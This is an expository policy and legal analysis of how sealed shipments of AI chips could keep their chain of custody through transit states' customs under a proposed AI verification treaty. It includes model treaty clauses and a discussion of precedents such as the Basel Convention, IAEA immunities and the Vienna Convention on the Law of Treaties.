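Customs officers learn little about the other crates by opening one. If a smuggler had hidden contraband in one of the eight crates, officers who opened a crate at random would have a one-in-eight chance of finding it. They should use the scans to decide which crate to open. The verification body would benefit too, since the other seven seals would stay in place.

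### Direct flights

The verification body could avoid State T's customs by not stopping there. Passenger airlines fly non-stop from Taipei to California and several European cities, and carry freight under the cabin. Large cargo aircraft often stop to refuel on such routes because a full load shortens their range, but eight crates are far less than that.

A charter costs more. If a long-haul charter cost $600,000, it would add 7.5 percent to the cost of $8 million worth of chips, but only 0.3 percent to the cost of $200 million worth. Waiting for a larger load would therefore make sense if the chips could be stored securely in the meantime.

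Shippers of other sensitive goods have taken elaborate measures to avoid transit states. Between November 1992 and January 1993, the *Akatsuki Maru* carried about 1.5 tonnes of plutonium from France to Japan without calling at a port, escorted by an armed coast guard ship. The voyage took about two months, and several governments asked the ship to stay out of their waters. Chips would cause much less fear, but a two-month voyage would seriously delay hardware that loses value quickly.

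A direct flight could still be diverted. Airlines name alternate airports in their flight plans, so the verification body could ask for alternates in countries that had joined the agreement and could tell their customs services about the crates beforehand. The captain must remain free to land anywhere in an emergency. After such a landing, an escort on board could stay close to the crates, but only as long as local officials allowed it.

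### State aircraft and warships

Government transport offers stronger protection. The Chicago Convention classes aircraft used in military, customs and police services as state aircraft and forbids them to fly over or land in another country without its permission. States generally accept that foreign officials may not board or search a state aircraft that has landed with permission. But State T, or any other country along the route, could refuse permission or ask what was on board.

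In November 1994, US Air Force transport aircraft flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan to the United States in an operation called Project Sapphire. They refuelled in the air and did not land on the way. Few air forces could do this, and those that could would probably not do it for routine commercial deliveries.

A state can also refuse to honor a claim of immunity. In April 2001, a US Navy surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. The United States insisted that the aircraft was immune, but Chinese personnel boarded and examined it, and it returned home disassembled that July. A transport aircraft carrying chips would be less provocative than a spy plane, but it could still end up at the airfield of a rival that wanted to see its cargo.

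Warships have similar protection under the Law of the Sea Convention. In October 2012, Ghana detained an Argentine navy training ship, the *Libertad*, in the port of Tema over a debt claim. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered its release that December and affirmed that warships have immunity in port as well as at sea. Government cargo ships have immunity on the high seas only while on non-commercial service, which would be hard to claim for a company's chips. Any ship's immunity stops protecting the crates once they are unloaded.

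Sovereign carriers also leave the crates in the hands of one party's military for the whole flight, a problem that commercial carriers mostly avoid. If State A's air force flew the crates, State T's customs could not inspect them, but State B might reasonably fear an implant from State A more than an inspection in State T. An escort from the verification body would have to stay with the crates throughout, on an aircraft whose crew answered to one of the parties under inspection. For most shipments, a civilian non-stop flight with treaty seals and an escort would be cheaper and easier for both sides to trust.

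## What would a treaty have to require of transit states?

Scans, inner seals and joint openings can satisfy customs without breaking the chain of custody, but only if State T's officers agree to use them. A treaty would have to require that cooperation. No agreement in force does so for AI chips, and the most detailed draft does not address it.

### What the MIRI draft covers

Under Article V of the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, a party must give the verification body at least 14 days' notice before it moves any AI chips, at home or abroad. The transfer needs the body's approval, and its inspectors must have a chance to observe it. For an international transfer, the sending and receiving parties also coordinate with the body on routing, custody and receipt. In an emergency, a party may move chips first and notify the body as soon as it can.

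These duties fall on State A and State B but not on State T, although the route runs through its airport. Article V requires parties to give inspectors timely access to transport hubs, but that requirement is in a paragraph about consolidating chips within each party's own borders. Even if it also applied to transit, it would only let an inspector into the warehouse and would not stop a customs officer from opening the fifth crate.

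Article VI creates a different problem because the draft does not define a transfer. The article presumes that the verification body will approve transfers between parties and refuse transfers to non-party states or "entities outside a Party State". If State T has not joined the treaty, handing the crates to a cargo handler there could count as a transfer, and the body would normally have to refuse the route. If only the final destination counts, the route is allowed, but State T's customs service keeps all its powers.

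The other articles do not fill the gap. The draft has no article on privileges and immunities, and it promises secure transit only to whistleblowers and their families. Article XI's dispute procedure gives a party accused of a breach 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, by which time the crates would probably be in State B. Article XII bears most directly on a crate in transit, but it allows parties, as a last resort, to seize covered chip clusters on credible evidence of a prohibited AI project. Each crate holds enough chips to count as a covered cluster.

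The drafters leave much of the detail to annexes and expect several agreements to each cover part of the subject, so a separate transit agreement would fit their plan.

Other proposals would give customs more reason to intervene. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, would have national customs agencies inspect chip shipments, verify registration records and seize undeclared hardware. If officers in every country on a route did this by hand, they would open shipments more often, so they would need a way to check the registration from a seal number or an electronic record without opening the shipment.

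*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes holding the latest holder in the chain of custody responsible for a diverted chip. Under that rule, a customs service that opened a sealed crate would become its latest holder, so it might prefer to leave the crate shut. But responsibility is hard to establish across borders. Avellar and Grunewald would trace the paperwork for only a random sample of exported chips, because following every chip would involve too many jurisdictions and intermediaries.

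### Eight clauses for a transit agreement

A transit agreement for chips would need about eight clauses. Each has a close precedent in existing rules, but no treaty combines them or applies them to commercial electronics, so the list below is a proposal.

| Clause | Purpose | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Protected status for declared shipments, whoever owns them | Covers chips that belong to companies | IAEA immunity for property in its custody |
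| Notice to the transit state, and its consent | Lets customs check the papers before the crates land | Basel Convention on hazardous waste |
| Exemption from duties and individual permits | Removes common reasons for holding a crate | IAEA exemption for articles for official use |
| No opening except on stated grounds | Ends random and unexplained openings | TIR rule on sealed goods en route |
| Joint opening within a time limit, or return to sender | Settles a suspicion and preserves continuity of knowledge | Challenge and return for consular bags |
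| Emergency opening | Lets officials deal with fire or danger to life | EU rule on removing customs seals |
| Record and immediate report of any opening | Tells inspectors what to recheck | Entries in a TIR carnet |
| Matching national law and a contact point at each port | Gives officers rules they can apply | IAEA protocols with airport customs |

#### Status, notice and permits

Protected status would begin when inspectors seal a crate and end when they check it in State B. State T would likely object that this gives a company's freight a privilege that governments reserve for diplomats and inspectors. But the status could be much narrower than theirs, protecting only the sealed package and leaving the owner and the airline subject to State T's courts.

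The Basel Convention of 1989 shows how consent might work. Before hazardous waste leaves, the exporting state normally needs written consent from each transit state that has joined the convention, and those states have 60 days to respond. Chips lose value too quickly for a 60-day wait before each shipment. But the convention also lets one notification cover regular shipments through the same customs offices for up to 12 months. State T could approve a route once a year and then receive the same 14 days' notice that the MIRI draft already requires for the verification body.

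Customs would learn arrival times from the airline's cargo data, though perhaps only hours ahead. If the verification body worries about revealing them earlier, the sender could give the route and approximate date two weeks in advance and withhold the flight and seal numbers until departure.

Customs transit already suspends duties, so the permit exemption matters more than relief from duties. Fourteen days' notice would not satisfy Malaysia's rule for AI chips, which requires 30 days where it applies. A standing permit for declared shipments would solve the timing problem. Export control officials would worry about losing track of goods that other governments expect them to monitor, and about sanctions if something went wrong. The declaration could give them the same information as a permit application, and the other parties could promise not to penalise State T for letting a declared crate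 through.

#### Opening, return and emergencies

Customs services will say they need random checks because smugglers exploit any category of cargo that officers never examine. The clause would still allow random scanning and weighing, but not random openings. Arms control offers a precedent for this limit. According to Scher and colleagues, the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors weigh, and sometimes X-ray, large vehicles leaving certain missile plants, but did not let them inside the trucks. If State T insisted on random openings too, the treaty could allow a small yearly quota of joint openings. For comparison, the MIRI draft limits challenge inspections, which follow up suspicions at a particular site, to 20 a year in any one country.

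The treaty would have to set a time limit because either side could stall, the verification body by never sending an inspector or State T by challenging every crate. The draft gives a state 24 hours to admit challenge inspectors, and the same period would be reasonable for getting an inspector to an airport.

Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate with verification as a procedural violation, so no one would have to prove the reason for the refusal. If this rule applied to transit, the verification body would be in breach if it repeatedly failed to attend, and State T would be in breach if it repeatedly made challenges without stating a ground.

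Emergencies are harder to regulate. Firefighters can't wait for an inspector, and a treaty that required them to would be dangerous and would be ignored. But a false fire alarm could give someone 20 minutes alone with the crates. The best safeguard is to treat every emergency opening as a custody break, even when the emergency is real. Inspectors would then recheck the chips as thoroughly as after an unexplained opening, so a false alarm would not help anyone hide tampering.

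#### Records and national law

State T may not want the record of an opening to identify its officers to a foreign organisation, so the record could list staff numbers instead of names. An intelligence service that secretly searched a crate would not report it, but the duty to report openings would still be useful, because any unreported opening would breach the treaty, whatever the motive.

A customs officer might also reveal a secret search. The draft's whistleblower protections cover public officials who report evasion of verification, and parties must offer them asylum or humanitarian protection.

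The treaty's clauses would not help if the customs officer on duty didn't know about them. Officers follow their customs code and standing instructions, so each party would have to write the clauses into both. The United States did something similar for chemical weapons when it passed an implementation act in 1998 and the Department of Commerce issued regulations.

A small hub might object to the cost of staffing a contact point around the clock for a few crates a month. Under the draft, the members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, fund the verification body's regular budget, which could also pay for the contact points.

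### Model wording, and a suspicion of contraband

The following opening clause is this reference's own illustration. No government or organisation has proposed it.

> 1. A transit Party may scan, weigh and examine the outside of a declared package. It shall not open the package unless (a) the package or its treaty seal does not match the declaration; (b) a scan shows an object that the declaration does not explain; (c) the Party has specific and credible information that the package contains undeclared goods; or (d) a binding decision of the United Nations Security Council requires the Party to examine the contents.
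> 2. The Party shall give the verification body written notice of its ground for opening the package and keep the package in a locked room under continuous recording. The two shall open the package together within 24 hours of the notice.
> 3. If the verification body refuses or fails to attend, the Party may return the package unopened to the customs service of the sending Party. It may open the package alone only under paragraph 1(d).
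> 4. The Party may seize undeclared goods. It shall release the declared chips once both sides have counted them.
> 5. Officials may open a package at once to deal with fire, explosion or immediate danger to life.
> 6. The Party shall report any opening to the verification body immediately, and always before the package leaves its territory.

Suppose the eight crates land in State T at 9 p.m. A scan of the fifth crate shows a dense block under the trays, and the officers suspect drugs, which is a ground for opening the crate under paragraph 1(b). The airport's contact point reports this ground to the verification body's duty officer at 10 p.m., and customs locks the crate in a recorded room. The other seven crates leave on the morning flight with their seals intact.

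An inspector arrives at 2 p.m., and the two sides open the crate. If the block is a steel bracket that the packers added and forgot to declare, the inspector fits a new treaty seal. The crate leaves that evening, about 12 hours late, without a break in continuity of knowledge.

If the block is cocaine, State T keeps the drugs and can prosecute. After the count, the chips can continue. But either someone hid the drugs before the crate was sealed, while the inspectors were watching, or someone has found a way past the seal. Either way, the inspectors can no longer rely on the seals on the other seven crates, so they will have to recheck the whole consignment in State B.

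If no inspector arrives by 10 p.m. on the second day, State T may send the crate back. Paragraph 3 requires the crate to go to State A's customs service instead of the sender, so a smuggler would not recover any drugs inside. State A could open the crate with the verification body and invite State T's officers to watch.

State T might also invent a tip so that it can study the chips. The clause can't prevent this, since the verification body can't check State T's intelligence. But State T would gain at most a supervised look at a few trays, which is much less useful for spying than an hour alone with them.

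### What a transit state would want in return

Even a government that supported the agreement's aims would have good reasons to hesitate before giving up its power to open crates.

A transit state such as State T may distrust the states in charge of verification. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China can each veto the verification body's decisions, and the body must pass everything it receives to both countries unfiltered. A report from State T's airport could therefore show two foreign intelligence services how its officers choose cargo and what its scanners can see. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could compromise sensitive information and centralise power. A transit agreement could partly address these concerns by letting State T keep the recordings and by limiting reports to the facts about the crate.

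State T would also want assurance that the terms would stay the same. Amendments to the draft take effect when the members of the Executive Council agree, and other parties can only recommend changes. Washington and Beijing could therefore extend a 24-hour wait to a week after a hub had accepted it. Amendments to the transit clauses should require the consent of every state that applies those clauses.

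Liability is a more practical concern. State T would want protection from blame over forged seals, and it would want to know who pays for storage, missed flights and return freight. The natural choice is for the verification body to pay if the crate turns out to be in order, and for the sender to pay if it doesn't.

State T should be able to withdraw its consent to a route after reasonable notice, and to refuse a particular crate before it arrives. These rights preserve most of its sovereign control over what enters the country. Using them would cause the verification body some delay, but it would not lose custody of the shipment.

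Hubs that use AI chips have another reason to cooperate. Under the draft, only parties to the treaty may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and the verification body presumes against selling chips to non-parties. Malaysia and Singapore both have large data centre industries, so they would probably want to join to get chips. A hub with little use for the chips would need another incentive, perhaps a handling fee.

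### Transit states outside the agreement

If State T does not join, the clauses do not bind it. Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. A commentary on the convention, *Article 34*, traces the rule to the sovereignty and independence of states and notes that it is not absolute. *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025) describes a very similar provision for treaties that involve international organisations, so making the verification body a party would not avoid the rule.

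The main way to bind a state outside the treaty is to get its agreement. Under Article 35 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, such a state takes on an obligation if the parties intend this and it expressly accepts in writing. Article 38, reproduced in *Session 11 VCLT Articles 39. and 40*, also allows a treaty rule to bind outside states once it has become customary international law. That normally takes widespread practice by states that regard the rule as binding, and no such practice exists yet because no one has shipped chips under a treaty seal.

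Under Article 37, once a state outside the treaty has accepted an obligation, changing it requires the consent of that state and the parties, unless they agreed otherwise. A hub that accepted the transit clauses from outside would therefore be better protected against new terms than a party to the MIRI draft, because the Executive Council could bind parties by amendment. A government that distrusts the council and doesn't need many chips could be better off staying outside and signing a transit agreement.

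Such an agreement could be between State T and State A alone, but it would be better for the verification body to sign too, because its inspectors would then have their own right to enter the warehouse. Article 102 of the UN Charter (*Chapter XVI*) requires members to register their treaties with the UN, which publishes them. A party to an unregistered treaty cannot invoke it before any UN organ, including the International Court of Justice. The agreement would therefore have to be public, but shipment dates and flight numbers could stay in confidential notices.

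Negotiating with every possible hub would take years. Approving only certain routes would be much faster, and the verification body could do this under the draft as written because it must approve every transfer. It could refuse any route with a stop in a state that has not accepted the clauses. It could also approve only airports that an inspector can reach within 12 hours, the limit the draft suggests for getting inspectors from an international airport to any declared cluster.

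| Approach | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transit state joins the agreement | Same rules at every member's airports | Some hubs may refuse |
| Separate transit agreement | Binds a state that will not join | Slow, and terms may differ between hubs |
| Approved routes only | Needs no consent from the states it avoids | No protection if a flight diverts |

The approaches work best together. The verification body could start with direct flights and the few hubs in states that had signed, then add hubs as more states signed. Scher and Thiergart note that concentrating AI chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial to verification. Concentrating shipments on a few routes would likewise reduce the number of transit states whose participation is crucial. Countries with alternate airports on those routes should sign too, in case a flight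 diverts.

### Taiwan

Most advanced chips are first shipped from Taiwan, so its customs service would handle more of these crates than almost any other. Taiwan is usually the exporter rather than a transit point, but its customs officers could break a treaty seal just as easily before the first flight. Taiwan is unlikely to sign the treaty in the ordinary way, because it is not a UN member and China claims it as its own territory. Even Article 35 would be hard to apply, since it covers a "third State" and China would object to Taiwan being called one.

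Scher and colleagues point to nuclear safeguards as a model. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but has said it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, or a declaration by Taiwan that it will follow the AI agreement and accept inspections.

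A declaration alone would not give customs officers at Taoyuan airport instructions to follow, so Taiwan would also have to change its own customs rules, which it could do without anyone's recognition. Trade law offers another model for the international arrangement. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", a status that China, also a member, has tolerated since. Beijing might find it easier to accept a technical arrangement between the verification body and Taiwan's customs service under that name than anything that looked like a treaty.

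The nuclear model would be hard to copy in one respect. The United States could act as the third partner there because China was not running the inspections, whereas in the MIRI draft China would help direct the verification body and could veto any arrangement with Taiwan. Taipei might refuse to let Chinese officials inspect its most valuable factories and its main airport. Inspectors from other countries could do the work instead, but under the draft their findings would still go to Beijing. Any workable arrangement would probably have to limit what the inspectors passed on.

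### When treaties conflict

Security Council sanctions can require State T to inspect cargo linked to North Korea, and Article 103 of the UN Charter gives that duty priority over a promise to leave crates shut. The extent of that priority is less clear. *The Scope of the Supremacy Clause of the United Nations Charter* (2008) calls the article's precise meaning "something of a mystery". *Article 103 of the United Nations Charter* notes that courts and scholars have discussed the article only in the context of conflicts with binding Security Council decisions.

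A transit agreement could avoid most of that uncertainty, because Article 103 applies only when two obligations conflict. Paragraph 1(d) of the model clause permits any opening that the Council requires. State T would normally open the crate with an inspector present, which meets both duties because a duty to inspect cargo doesn't require the state to inspect it alone. The paragraph includes the word "binding" because a state could otherwise cite a resolution that only called for inspections, such as the 2009 one, as a reason to open any crate.

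Conflicts with other treaties are harder to resolve. Governments often promise to help one another investigate customs offences. If State T had made that promise to State C, which is outside the chip agreement, it might have to search a crate for State C that it had promised State A to keep closed. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention, State T would still be bound by each promise to the state that received it, so it would have to break one of them or offer State C a joint opening. State T should check its existing agreements before it signs the chip agreement.

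National security is the exception most likely to undermine the rule. A WTO panel has already allowed Russia to restrict transit on security grounds. If State T could open a crate whenever it judged this necessary for its security, the verification body would have very little protection in a crisis. But governments rarely give up the right to protect themselves, so many would refuse to sign a treaty with no security exception.

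A compromise would let State T invoke the security exception to refuse a crate or send it back, but not to open it. This would satisfy a government that fears a cargo, since it usually wants the cargo out of the country. It would not let a government use the exception to find out what its rival is shipping, which is the use the verification body most needs to prevent.

Article XII of the MIRI draft includes a power to seize chip clusters, which would need a similar limit. Otherwise, a party could ignore every transit clause by claiming credible evidence that a declared crate was on its way to a secret project. The Executive Council would review the seizure only after the party had taken the crate. For declared shipments, the transit agreement could require the council's approval before any seizure and let the state hold the crate, unopened and under joint guard, until the council decided.
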